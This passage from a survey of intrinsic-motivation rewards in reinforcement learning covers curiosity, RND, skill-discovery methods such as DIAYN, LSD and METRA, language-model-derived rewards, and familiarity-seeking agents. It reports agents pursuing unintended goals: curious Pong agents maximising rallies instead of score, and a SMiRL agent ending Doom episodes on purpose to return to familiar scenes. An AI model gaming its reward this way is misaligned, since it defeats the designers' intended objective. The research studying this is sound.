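In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Hitting a brick removes it and earns points. As the agent removes bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore gets the most intrinsic reward by keeping the ball in play and breaking bricks, which also raises its score.

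*Pong* also rewards a curious agent for keeping the ball in play, but here a player scores when the opponent misses, which ends the rally. When Burda and colleagues ran a curious agent against the computer opponent, the games kept getting longer while the score levelled off. They concluded that the agent was maximising the number of bounces rather than its score.

With a curious agent on both sides, the score was not a useful measure, so the researchers measured the length of the games. The rallies grew until they hit a limit of the Atari emulator, which started cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the paddles. The agents' policy then broke down because training had not prepared it for that screen.

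These two games are the study's best evidence for a hidden goal. The reward formula has no term for balls or rallies, but agents in both games came to prefer long rallies because of how the game moves the ball and what happens after a miss. This preference helps the score in *Breakout*, which gives points for keeping the ball in play, but not in *Pong*, which gives them for ending the rally.

### A television in the maze

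Researchers call a curious agent's attraction to anything random the *noisy-television problem*. Burda and colleagues didn't notice it in their games, so they built an environment to produce it.

The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With a curiosity reward added, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Agents using either random or inverse-dynamics features learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently after long training.

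Inverse-dynamics features are supposed to filter out irrelevant noise, but they ignore randomness only if the agent doesn't trigger it. In an earlier test, Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the *Doom* picture with white noise, and their agent still achieved a perfect score, while an agent that predicted pixels did much worse. The agent's actions didn't affect that noise. The television in the maze changes when the agent presses a button, so a change of picture helps identify which action the agent took. Training the network to identify actions would then push it to encode the picture.

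The problem soon appeared in an ordinary game. The RND experiments used *sticky actions*, meaning that the environment sometimes repeated the agent's previous action in place of the new one. Researchers usually add them to stop agents from memorising a fixed series of moves. One agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* received the game score plus a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, and it ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether a step near the boundary would take the agent across, so they had the same effect as the television. The agent's mean score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without any bonus.

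The RND reward avoids this problem by changing what the agent has to predict. A frozen random network turns the current observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to produce the same list. The correct list depends only on the current observation, so a coin toss leaves no permanent error. The error is large only for observations unlike those the agent has already seen. In the same game, this agent averaged 8,152 points.

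However, RND can also lead agents to pursue goals that nobody intended. Once the agents had collected all the points they knew how to get, they often kept seeking out danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, which would keep the reward for them high.

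Rewarding the agent for observations it has rarely seen doesn't remove its attraction to random displays either. Viteri and colleagues prove this for one such bonus in their imaginary alarm machine. If the bonus adds up over 64 steps or more, every optimal policy gives up the informative inspection and keeps the random display running. A different remedy is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of prediction errors, since predictions of pure noise can't improve. The idea dates from the early 1990s, but the improvement is hard to compute efficiently, and researchers were still working on it in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025).

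### Later Atari tests that added the score

Researchers more often add a curiosity reward to an extrinsic reward, such as a game's score, than use it alone. The total reward is then the extrinsic reward plus the curiosity reward multiplied by a weight, β. Burda and colleagues tried this as a side experiment on five Atari games where points are rare. Adding the curiosity reward raised the mean score in four of the games, but the researchers considered the differences small.

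*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) reports a much broader test on 60 Atari games. Every agent used the same learning algorithm, and the bonuses compared included curiosity with inverse-dynamics features, RND and *pseudo-counts*, which use a density model to estimate how often the agent has seen a similar screen. The baseline, ε-greedy, had no bonus. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one.

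In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and the pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points, far above the baseline, while inverse-dynamics curiosity scored only slightly above it. In six other games known for difficult exploration, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in *Gravitar*, where the baseline was clearly better. Across all 60 games, each bonus raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. Neither tuning two of the methods on different games nor training on a billion frames for a smaller set of games changed this. The table gives scores for seven of the games after 50 million frames.

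| Game | No bonus | Inverse-dynamics curiosity | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 1,161 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| *Private Eye* | 128 | 12,156 | 320 | 949 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 951 | 991 | 636 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 3,332 | 5,037 | 19,228 |
| *Atlantis* | 831,286 | 763,538 | 807,958 | 805,574 |
| *Ice Hockey* | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −3.8 |
| *Pong* | 19.5 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.9 |

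Agents driven only by curiosity could do worse than random play in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, but adding inverse-dynamics curiosity to the score did little harm in either game. It also did little harm in *Pong*, where the agents went for points rather than endless rallies. A small bonus evidently doesn't override a score that the agent can easily find.

These results weaken one common reading of the 2018 study, that novelty reliably leads towards points. If it did, adding a reward for novelty should have helped in more games than it hurt. The results don't contradict the study itself, which tested what curious agents do without a score. One reply is that a strong learning algorithm doesn't need the help. Ali Taïga and colleagues similarly suggest that because their algorithm replays important experiences more often, it can learn from a rare success without a bonus that sends it back there.

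Guo and colleagues got better results with a different feature map. They tested their agent on ten Atari games with difficult exploration, using the score plus a curiosity bonus as its reward. A larger version of the agent beat the human benchmark on all ten. Performance fell sharply when they replaced the learned features with fixed random ones. Burda and colleagues had found random features sufficient for many popular games, but apparently that doesn't extend to the hard ones.

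Even a helpful bonus may change which policy is best, as well as how fast the agent finds it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points this out for two recent bonuses, one of which (E3B) still uses inverse-dynamics features. Only bonuses of a special form are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and neither of these has that form.

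Researchers can avoid mixing the rewards by training the agent without a score first and introducing the score later. *APS* (2021) did this on 57 Atari games. Its median score, relative to human players, was three times that of DQN, a standard algorithm that had trained on the score for 10 million steps. Skills learned without a score can evidently help an agent earn one later, but this doesn't show that an agent driven only by curiosity will collect points.

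### Why the points went up

After seeing the scores, Burda and colleagues suggested that game designers guide players forward, much as architects and gardeners do. A designer puts something new behind each obstacle and gives points for getting past it, so an agent that looks for novelty follows the designer's path. Pathak and colleagues had already remarked that designers order the levels of a game so that players learn gradually. Neither group tested the idea. One test would be to shuffle the rooms of a game and change nothing else. Another would be to compare human-designed games with program-generated ones.

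The explanation is plausible for *Super Mario Bros.*, where the agent sees new scenery as it progresses. It is less plausible for *Breakout*, whose designers used only a wall, a ball and a paddle. The novelty there comes from the changing pattern of broken bricks, which the agent has to stay alive to see.

Resets could explain some of the same scores without skilful pacing. If failure always leads back to a familiar opening, a curious agent learns to avoid failure. If so, the effect should weaken when each episode begins somewhere unfamiliar, or when the agent's bonus depends only on what it has seen in the current episode.

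*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) comes close to testing this, but it uses RND and E3B instead of the 2018 curiosity reward. RND has a lifelong memory, while E3B starts afresh in each episode. RND worked well and E3B did poorly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where every game begins in the same room. E3B did better than RND in Habitat, a simulator that places the agent in a different indoor space each time. These results fit the reset explanation, but the two bonuses also differ in their features and formulas, which could have affected the results.

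Many scores may also track how long the agent survives. Burda and colleagues give the example of *Breakout*, where a reward for staying alive is enough to score well. Agents trained to avoid surprise also learn to stay alive in some games. If opposite rewards both lead to survival, a high score in such a game is weak evidence for the value of novelty. A survival reward would also have been a far better baseline than random play for all 48 games. *Pong* supports this explanation too, because a longer game there does not mean a higher score, and the curious agent pursued longer games.

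The games' simple visuals may also have helped. Burda and colleagues suggest that popular test games are less visually complex than people think, because a random network encodes them well enough. Much of what moves on an Atari screen is something the player can hit, dodge or collect. With few irrelevant moving things to watch, such as leaves or clouds, a curious agent tends to attend to the things that earn points.

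Guo and colleagues' results on eight 3-D tasks support the same conclusion. The agent sees each task in first person, and the shapes, colours and positions of objects change in every episode. On most of the tasks, neither RND nor inverse-dynamics curiosity earned any points, even with the score added to the reward. RND earned the maximum score on a task that mainly requires moving through space, as did a version of Guo and colleagues' agent that predicted fixed random features. Both failed on tasks that require handling objects or using tools. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting random features leads an agent to explore places rather than objects. If so, a reward that looks neutral would contain a hidden goal, which might go unnoticed on most Atari games.

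Newer games suggest that the designers' pacing isn't enough on its own. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) used Game Boy titles such as *Pokémon Red* and *Link's Awakening*. The designers of these games guided players at least as carefully as Atari designers did, but Ashok and colleagues write that curiosity alone can't complete them. Their agents earned a reward for reaching screens that differed, as measured on random features, from those seen earlier in the same episode. Many learned a single route to one very novel screen, such as the entrance to a new map. To find a wider range of behaviour, the researchers had to train further agents that got no reward for anything the previous ones had found.

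*Crafter*, a survival game built to test agents, has an explicit progression in which players need simple tools to make better ones. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced the game, reports scores of 2.0% for RND and 2.1% for Plan2Explore, another method that needs no game reward, compared with 1.6% for random play. The agents trained for only a million steps, but they sometimes made a stone sword, which comes several stages into the progression. In a later comparison, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), an agent with a reward tailored to *Crafter* beat agents rewarded for entropy or information gain on most measures of exploration.

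These explanations can all be true, and they overlap because the same people arranged the levels and wrote the rules for dying and scoring. Resets and survival explain the results in *Breakout* and *Pong* with the fewest assumptions. Simple pictures would explain why a random network was good enough on Atari and failed in most of the 3-D tasks. The designers' skill at pacing may well have helped in *Super Mario Bros.*, but a curious agent could also have reached level 11 simply because the game puts each new level behind the last and sends a player that dies back to familiar scenes.

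## Experiments that change the features or the sensor

An agent in a video game receives the screen as a single image, so it is hard to change what the agent attends to without also changing how well it learns. Simulated robots are easier to experiment on because the simulator stores the robot's position, joint angles and speeds as separate numbers. A designer can choose which of these the intrinsic reward depends on without changing the robot or the reward formula.

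The clearest experiments of this kind come from skill discovery, where the designer must choose which observations are used to tell behaviours apart.

### How DIAYN tells skills apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, one of the most widely used methods of skill discovery. At the start of each episode, the program draws a label z, such as a number from 1 to 5, with every label equally likely. The policy receives the label along with the observation and keeps it until the episode ends. A *skill* is the policy's behaviour under one label. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at each state the agent visits and guesses the label. The agent's reward is

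r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label after seeing state s, and p(z) is the label's probability beforehand, here 1/5. The discriminator trains on the states the agent has visited, and the policy trains to visit states that make the label easier to guess.

With five labels, the reward is zero when the discriminator does no better than chance and reaches its maximum of log 5, about 1.61, when the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct label. Making the skills more different beyond that point doesn't increase the reward.

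This reward is part of a longer objective:

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

The first term on the right-hand side is highest when the agent uses all the labels equally often. The second rewards states that reveal the label, and the third, which has a weight of 0.1, rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. Nobody can calculate H(Z | S) exactly for a complex robot, so the discriminator estimates it, which makes the whole expression a lower bound on the true objective.

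Several of these details also affect what the agent prefers. For example, although −log p(z) is a constant, Eysenbach and colleagues point out that without it the reward is never positive, so the agent would gain by ending episodes quickly. They suggest removing it in tasks such as mountain car, where a car has to get out of a valley and a quick finish is desirable.

The random-action term affects where the border between skills falls. If two skills divide a grid between them, an agent near the border has to act less randomly to avoid straying into the other skill's half. The objective therefore favours short borders, such as one across the width of a long room or at a bottleneck like a doorway.

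The designer also fixes the probability of each label. An earlier method, VIC, learned these probabilities, but it kept sampling the skills that were already distinctive, so it soon trained only a handful.

DIAYN produced varied behaviour without any task reward. A simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, flip and fall over. A four-legged robot called the ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, though never in a straight line.

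### The x-y prior

The ant's observation contains 111 numbers, so there are many ways to make skills distinguishable. For a task in which the ant had to walk to five points in order, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass. The reward became log q(z | f(s)) − log p(z), where the feature map f extracts the centre of mass. The ant did better at the task with this change. The researchers described the change as a form of supervision and used it in no other experiment.

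Later researchers often restricted the discriminator's input to the robot's horizontal coordinates, a practice known as the *x-y prior*. When the discriminator receives data from every joint, the ant can earn the full reward of 1.61 either by holding five slightly different postures or by walking to five different places. With only x and y as input, the same reward formula gives nothing for the postures, so the ant has to travel to earn a reward.

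Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution Is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, tested how much this matters for trained agents. They used DIAYN and a related method, DADS, which rewards a skill when its label makes the next movement predictable and the other labels don't. With each method, they trained an ant to perform five skills on an open plane. The environment also penalized the ant for using energy, and the researchers added the skill reward to this penalty with a weight of 4.

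Coverage was the number of cells, out of 1,024 dividing the plane, in which at least one episode ended. The count included versions of the skills from many points in training, so a cell still counted even if the ant later stopped going there.

They then removed the x-y prior, so that the skills could differ in any part of the ant's state, and retrained both methods with five random seeds. Coverage fell by 40% for DIAYN and by about 75% for DADS.

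This shows that the feature map affects where the ants go. It doesn't show that their behaviour became less varied overall, because the researchers measured coverage only in x and y, the same coordinates that the prior singled out. New ways of standing would not have increased this coverage. The energy penalty also favoured standing still. Chalumeau and colleagues expect the prior to matter less where the environment's own reward encourages exploration. In a separate test, the results for DADS on this task varied greatly with the reward weights, so the fourfold drop may not carry over to other settings.

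Chalumeau and colleagues compared skill discovery with evolutionary algorithms, some of which defined variety by x-y position. They gave the skill-discovery methods the x-y position too, to make the comparison fair.

When they wanted the ant to find varied ways of running forward, they instead described each behaviour by the share of time each foot touched the ground. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm given this description, scored 908,000 on a combined measure of variety and performance. AURORA, another evolutionary algorithm, had to learn its own description from the ant's trajectories and scored 582,000.

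But the researchers also tested the two algorithms' behaviours after weakening one of the robot's legs or changing gravity, and AURORA did almost as well as MAP-Elites. Part of the gap in the first measure may have come from judging AURORA by a description that only MAP-Elites used. The experiment that removed the x-y prior has no comparable second measure, so it is harder to say what the ants lost.

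### Rewarding distance instead of chosen coordinates

In *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) wanted robots to learn to move without being told which coordinates mattered. They object that the x-y prior requires a person to choose the coordinates and makes the agent neglect any behaviour that isn't locomotion.

They trace the static postures to mutual information itself. Because it ignores scale, a twitch that identifies the skill is worth as much as a long walk and is usually easier to learn. Their method, LSD, replaces it with

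maximise E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

Here s_0 and s_T are the first and last states of an episode, φ is a learned feature map, and z is a direction in the feature space. The agent's reward increases as its features move farther in the direction z. Without the constraint, the reward could increase because φ produced larger numbers while the robot stood still. The constraint prevents this by keeping the distance between any two states' features no larger than the distance between the states themselves.

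The total reward also splits into a reward for each step:

r = (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))ᵀz

In tests without the x-y prior, DIAYN and DADS taught the ant to hold postures, while LSD taught it to walk far in almost every direction. Even without the prior, LSD covered more of the plane than DIAYN and DADS did with it. Rewarding distance therefore increased coverage more than giving the discriminator the x-y coordinates did.

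LSD removes the stated preference for x and y but introduces a preference for large changes, and the size of a change depends on the units. Suppose the ant can move up to 10 units from its starting point, while a joint can turn by at most 1 unit. If z has length 1, a walking skill can get a reward of up to 10 and a posture can get up to 1. If the designer divides the position readings by 20, walking can get only 0.5, so the posture can get the larger reward.

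Park and colleagues normalise the state dimensions to reduce this effect, but they acknowledge that the skills still depend on the shape of the region the robot can reach in the normalised space. LSD mainly discovered locomotion when z was a continuous direction, probably in part because a joint has a limited range and an open plane doesn't.

The format of z also affects what the ant learns. With 16 separate labels instead of directions, and the same constraint on distance, the ant learned five ways of moving about, six ways of rotating, three poses and two flips.

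The researchers also had to choose coordinates when they moved from walking robots to a robot arm. They compared LSD with methods that reward control over an object and, for fairness, restricted every method to the object's part of the state. LSD moved the object in more directions than the other methods did, but the researchers had chosen the object as its focus.

LSD also needs a state space in which the distance between two states reflects how much they differ in ways that matter. Park and colleagues recognise that camera images may not meet this requirement. A slight turn of the camera can change almost every pixel, while an important object may occupy only a few.

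### Measuring distance in steps

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, kept LSD's reward for each step and changed the distance in the constraint. The distance between two states became the smallest number of steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. The constraint is then

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1

for any two states one step apart. Changing the encoding of a state doesn't change how long it takes to reach, so this distance can be used with images as well as joint angles.

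METRA's comparison with LSD nearly isolates the effect of the distance measure. When given direct access to the robots' state, both methods taught simulated robots to move. When the input was camera images of a four-legged robot and a humanoid, METRA was the only method in the study that taught them to travel in many directions.

METRA does not depend on the units of the state, but it favours states that take a long time to reach. The METRA paper says that the choice of distance determines the "priority" in which the agent learns behaviours. The skills have only a few dimensions (two for the ant and the humanoid, four for the four-legged robot), and METRA uses them to reach states that are as many time steps apart as possible. The ant therefore learns to run in every direction, but not to hold every pose. Pressing a light switch beside the robot would have low priority because it takes only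 a few time steps.

The designer of the environment can change this ranking. If stronger motors let the robot walk twice as fast, it reaches a distant wall in half as many steps, but a door on a timer still takes the same number of steps to open. The number of steps also depends on how long the simulator holds each action.

METRA gives little weight to changes that are hard to undo. Dropping off a ledge might take one step and climbing back 100. Distance in the feature space is the same in both directions, so φ has to keep the two states within one unit of each other. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that most movements in their test environments were about as easy to reverse as to make.

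For the experiments with camera images, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the agent could infer the robot's location from the picture. On a plain floor, two distant places might look identical, and no function of the picture could tell them apart. The other methods had the same coloured floor, so it doesn't explain METRA's advantage over them. But colouring the floor was a design choice that made travel visible in the agent's observations, although Park and colleagues say that they used no prior knowledge.

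Park and colleagues also measured success on the walking robots by how much ground the robots covered. Methods that reward novelty did badly on the ant, even with direct access to its state. They suggest that such methods can get stuck finding new combinations of joint angles. If so, those agents were still exploring, but in a way that the measure didn't count.

### Features that leave out noise

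Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, also used time, but to build the features for a curiosity-like reward. Their method, C-TeC, trains two encoders. One, φ, encodes the current state and action. The other, ψ, encodes a later state. Training brings the two codes close together when the later state comes from the same trajectory and pushes them apart when it comes from another one. The reward is the remaining distance:

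r = ‖φ(s_t, a_t) − ψ(s_f)‖

The program picks the later state s_f at random, favouring states that are closer in time. The agent therefore gets more reward in places where its future is hard to recognise.

If the encoders captured the statistics perfectly, the average reward would be

−D_KL(p(s_f | s_t, a_t) ‖ p(s_f)) = H(S_f | s_t, a_t) + E[log p(s_f)]

where p(s_f) is the distribution of later states across all the agent's stored experience. The entropy term rewards an unpredictable future. The other term is higher when the likely future states are familiar. C-TeC therefore favours places from which the agent could end up in many states it already knows, whereas an ordinary curiosity reward has no term for familiarity.

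This form also makes C-TeC resistant to some kinds of noise. Suppose a screen shows a new random picture at every step, whatever the agent does. The current picture contains no information about later ones, so it can't help match a state with its future, and training doesn't push the encoders to represent it. In the ideal formula, the pictures have the same distribution in both halves of the comparison and cancel out. When Mohamed and colleagues tested their agent with a noisy television, it performed as well as it did without the noise.

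The encoders would be more likely to keep a random change that lasts. If pressing a switch repainted the room in a random colour for the rest of the episode, for example, the colour would help them identify future states. C-TeC has no explicit list of details to ignore, but its training task favours details that persist or predict something later.

The result also depends on the structure of the networks. C-TeC became unreliable when the researchers replaced its two encoders with a single network that scored the state, action and future together. They also used different distance formulas in different environments, depending on which worked best.

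In one set of experiments, s_f contained the whole state. In another, it contained only the ant's x and y position, the humanoid's x, y and z position, or the position of a cube that a robot arm had to move. In both sets, C-TeC covered more states than RND, inverse-dynamics curiosity, APT and random play. The researchers again counted coverage only in the selected coordinates.

C-TeC had more mixed results against ETD, another method based on time. ETD rewards states that are many steps away from those the agent has already visited in the episode. The two did about equally well in an ant maze. C-TeC did better in a humanoid maze and in *Crafter*, while ETD did better with the robot arm. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that C-TeC did better in *Crafter* because its reward is based on possible future states, while ETD's is based on past ones.

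### Comparing 24 objectives

Keller and colleagues made a much broader comparison, covering 24 intrinsic rewards. Each agent explored with one of these rewards and trained a *world model*, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The researchers then trained policies for particular tasks inside the world model, without letting the agents practise those tasks in the environment.

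Every intrinsic reward was calculated from the world model's internal state, sometimes with additional features, so the way the model learned this state was part of the feature map. The experiments tested three ways of learning it. One reconstructs the current observation, another predicts an encoding of the next observation, and the third matches the internal state to an encoding of the current observation while discouraging redundant features.

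On 25 robot control tasks, the agents received readings from body sensors, such as joint positions. Many objectives produced policies that did as well as an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax Classic, a faster version of *Crafter*, the agents received images, and the best objective reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Many entropy objectives, and many based on skills or empowerment, beat random exploration on the robot tasks but gave no benefit in Craftax.

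The best-performing objectives also changed. With body sensors, several elaborate objectives in the curiosity family did about equally well, including CIG and a simpler measure of disagreement between networks. In Craftax, plain prediction error was among the best.

Not all of this can be attributed to the sensor. Keller and colleagues point out that the robots use continuous actions, while Craftax uses discrete ones. Craftax also has no realistic physics for a world model to exploit, and it requires planning many steps ahead. The agents explored for five million steps in Craftax and one million on the robot tasks, and the Craftax world model was much larger.

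The comparison is cleaner for Walker, a two-legged robot, because the researchers gave the same robot either body sensors or camera images. The agents explored in one version of the environment, and the researchers tested how well their world models supported standing, walking and running. Objectives based on skills or empowerment did much worse with images, while curiosity and entropy objectives held up well. This suggests that the sensor can change how the families of objectives compare even when the robot and tasks stay the same. With images, the best objectives still did about as well as task training, so Keller and colleagues think the low scores in Craftax come more from the environment than from the use of images.

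The best way of learning the internal state also depended on the sensor. The method that discourages duplicate features could work very well with Walker's body sensors, while reconstructing the observation worked well for curiosity and entropy when the agent had images. In Craftax, skill and empowerment objectives did better with the two methods that don't reconstruct the image. These comparisons are also confounded, because the three methods use different extra predictors and scale their training losses differently. Keller and colleagues therefore present them as comparisons between whole strategies.

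In another test, the agents could practise a task after exploring. The table shows how much exploring first improved their scores after a fixed amount of practice, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score. Each figure is an average over nine combinations of environment, sensor and representation method.

| Objective | Features used for the reward | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | The world model's internal state | 17.7% |
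| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | Features trained to identify the agent's action | 12.8% |
| C-TeC | Features trained to match states with their futures | 0.8% |
| RND | Outputs of a frozen random network | 20.1% |
| APT variant | Features trained to increase distances between neighbours | −1.7% |
| Proto-RL | Features organised around learned prototypes | 25.8% |

APT and Proto-RL both reward an agent for being far from its nearest neighbours in feature space, but their results differ by 27.5 percentage points. The features are a plausible cause. Keller and colleagues changed APT to train its features to increase the same distances it rewards, which the original APT doesn't do. This could make states look more novel without any change in the agent's behaviour. The two methods also use different numbers of neighbours and select them differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the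 features alone.

C-TeC did much worse here than in its designers' own tests, possibly because the trajectories it trained on were too short. With the setting that Keller and colleagues used, C-TeC would pick a future state about 100 steps ahead on average, but their exploration policies trained on imagined trajectories of only 15 steps.

Different objectives also prepared agents for different tasks in a simulated kitchen. After exploring with RND, the agent succeeded every time at the microwave task. Only Proto-RL led to any success with the bottom burner, at 20%, and no objective led to success with a hinged cabinet. The rewards may have directed the robot towards different objects, but the evidence is indirect. The results measure how useful the experience was for tasks people chose, and an agent may have spent time on something no task tested.

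### Asking a language model what is interesting

Keller and colleagues propose testing whether knowledge from pretrained visual models changes which intrinsic objectives work best. Other researchers have used *foundation models*, large networks trained on large amounts of text or images, much of it made by people, to measure interest itself.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to select tasks worth learning next, given what the agent can already do, because a formula for what people find interesting is hard to write. It combines this selection with a measure of the agent's learning progress. Its designers are open about the human prior and want the agent to share people's sense of what is interesting.

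*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) turns a language model's preferences into an intrinsic reward for *NetHack*, a complex dungeon game. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compared pairs of short messages from the game. Another network learned a reward from these comparisons, and an agent trained on that reward. This agent scored more points than one trained directly on the game's score, even though it never received the score during training.

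Klissarov and colleagues also changed the language model's instructions. When they asked it to prefer players who collected gold, the resulting agent collected about twice as much gold as the agent from the original instructions. When they asked it to prefer players who fought, the agent killed about two and a half times as many monsters. The method for turning preferences into a reward stayed the same, so this experiment is a version of the test for a hidden goal, with the designer's preference written in plain English.

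The instructions show only part of the preference, because they leave out what the language model learned about good play from its training data. The model also receives only messages as input, so it can't judge an event in *NetHack* that produces no message. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) uses images instead, asking a foundation model that handles both pictures and text which of two scenes is more interesting. It also rewards the agent for reaching situations where its world model is uncertain, which encourages it to explore beyond the scenes that the foundation model prefers.

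## Experiments that change the environment

A designer can also change an agent's behavior by changing only its environment, keeping the reward, features and sensors the same. The effect is clearest with two exactly opposite rewards. An agent rewarded for reaching unusual states explores in a world where nothing happens by itself, but can simply watch in a chaotic one. An agent rewarded for staying in familiar states stands still in the first world, but has to work to keep order in the second.

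### Rewarding an agent for the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, argued that new experiences are hard to come by only in simple simulated worlds, where little changes until the agent does something skilful. Weather, accidents and other people supply plenty of novelty in real life, and the harder problem is keeping things stable. Their agent therefore earns

r(s_t) = log p(s_t)

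where p is a probability model fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode. The policy also receives the model's parameters, so it can take into account how its actions will change what counts as familiar.

One test used a small version of *Tetris*, with a board of 4 by 10 cells and pieces made of three squares. The model treats the cells as independent and records how often each has been full. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, leaving it empty adds log 0.9 (−0.11) to the reward, while filling it adds log 0.1 (−2.30).

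The formula would reward a board that stayed full just as much as one that stayed empty. But the game keeps dropping pieces, so the only pattern a player can maintain is a low pile, which requires clearing rows. After 3,000 epochs of training, the agent played almost perfectly and didn't lose, matching an agent trained with a penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty, through RND or inverse-dynamics curiosity, built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores fell as training went on.

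The results were similar in two *Doom* scenarios where enemies throw fireballs. The agent rewarded for familiar states learned to dodge, and the novelty-seeking agents got worse over time. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge when rewarded for familiar states, whereas novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off.

Some of these results depended on changes to the games. In *Doom*, the agent at first learned to end each episode as quickly as possible, because that returned it to a similar opening scene. Resets discourage a curious agent from dying, but they encouraged this one to die. Berseth and colleagues therefore made the player invulnerable during training, using a setting called "god mode". In *Tetris*, the agent could end the game early by piling all the pieces into one tower, so the researchers made the board empty itself and let the episode continue.

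Without these changes, the same reward formula would have favoured losing on purpose. Since fireballs can't kill an invulnerable player, the agent presumably dodged them because explosions look unusual. The humanoid results depend less on how episodes end. With fixed-length episodes, the robot still learned to fall less often at the cliff and on a narrow pedestal.

Belikov proposes a similar remedy for intrinsic rewards in general, which is to limit the agent's energy so that it can't settle into a routine its reward would otherwise favour. This, too, would change what the agent does without altering its reward.

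Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments for their tests. To measure the instability, they compared the entropy of the states visited by three agents: one rewarded for novelty, one rewarded for familiar states and one acting at random. The table shows how much each trained agent's entropy differed from the random agent's.

| Game | Novelty reward (RND) | Familiarity reward (SMiRL) | Sum |
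|---|---|---|---|
| *Doom*: Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| *Tetris* | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *Doom*: Take Cover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| *Assault* | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| *Carnival* | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| *River Raid* | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| *Gravitar* | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In the *Doom* scenarios and *Tetris*, seeking novelty led to hardly more variety than pressing buttons at random, while an agent that sought familiar states could reduce the variety a great deal. In *Berzerk*, seeking novelty increased variety a great deal, but seeking familiar states could hardly reduce it. For this reason, Berseth and colleagues expected their method, which seeks familiar states, to do badly on most Atari games.

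Berseth and colleagues also loaded the model's memory, before the episode began, with a picture of a *Tetris* board showing a box or a checkerboard. The agent then stacked its pieces to resemble the picture. The designer's prior about which states are likely works directly as a goal here, although the reward is still log p(s). They suggest that designers could set tasks in a similar way by choosing what the agent observes, since this strongly affects what it finds surprising.

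### A maze and a map full of butterflies

The rewards compared in the *SMiRL* experiments differed in more than whether they favored novel or familiar states. For instance, RND retains information from earlier episodes, while the familiarity reward resets each episode. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison by training one agent on log p(s) and another on −log p(s), with the same learning algorithm and the same kind of probability model.

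The experiments placed these agents in two simple worlds, each with a 10-by-10 and a 32-by-32 version. One is a maze where only the agent moves. The other contains butterflies that move at random until the agent catches them. An agent scored a point for reaching the maze's goal or catching a butterfly, but neither agent received the points as reward.

In the maze, the surprise-maximising agent learned to find the goal, while the surprise-minimising agent stood still. In the butterfly environment, the surprise-minimising agent learned to catch butterflies, while the surprise-maximising agent learned to avoid them.

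The agents see a grid for each type of object, and the model records how often each cell has contained one. On an open 32-by-32 map, an agent that spends equal time in all 1,024 cells contributes about 11 bits of entropy, and one that stands still contributes none. In the maze, the agent's own movement is the only source of entropy, so the minimiser does best by not moving. But ten butterflies spread evenly over the map would contribute about 81 bits. An agent that caught them all early in the episode would remove most of that entropy while adding at most 11 bits by moving.

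The minimiser had the same reward in both environments, but an observer who saw it only with the butterflies might conclude that it was a hunter, while one who saw it only in the maze might think it had learned nothing.

### An agent that chooses its own sign

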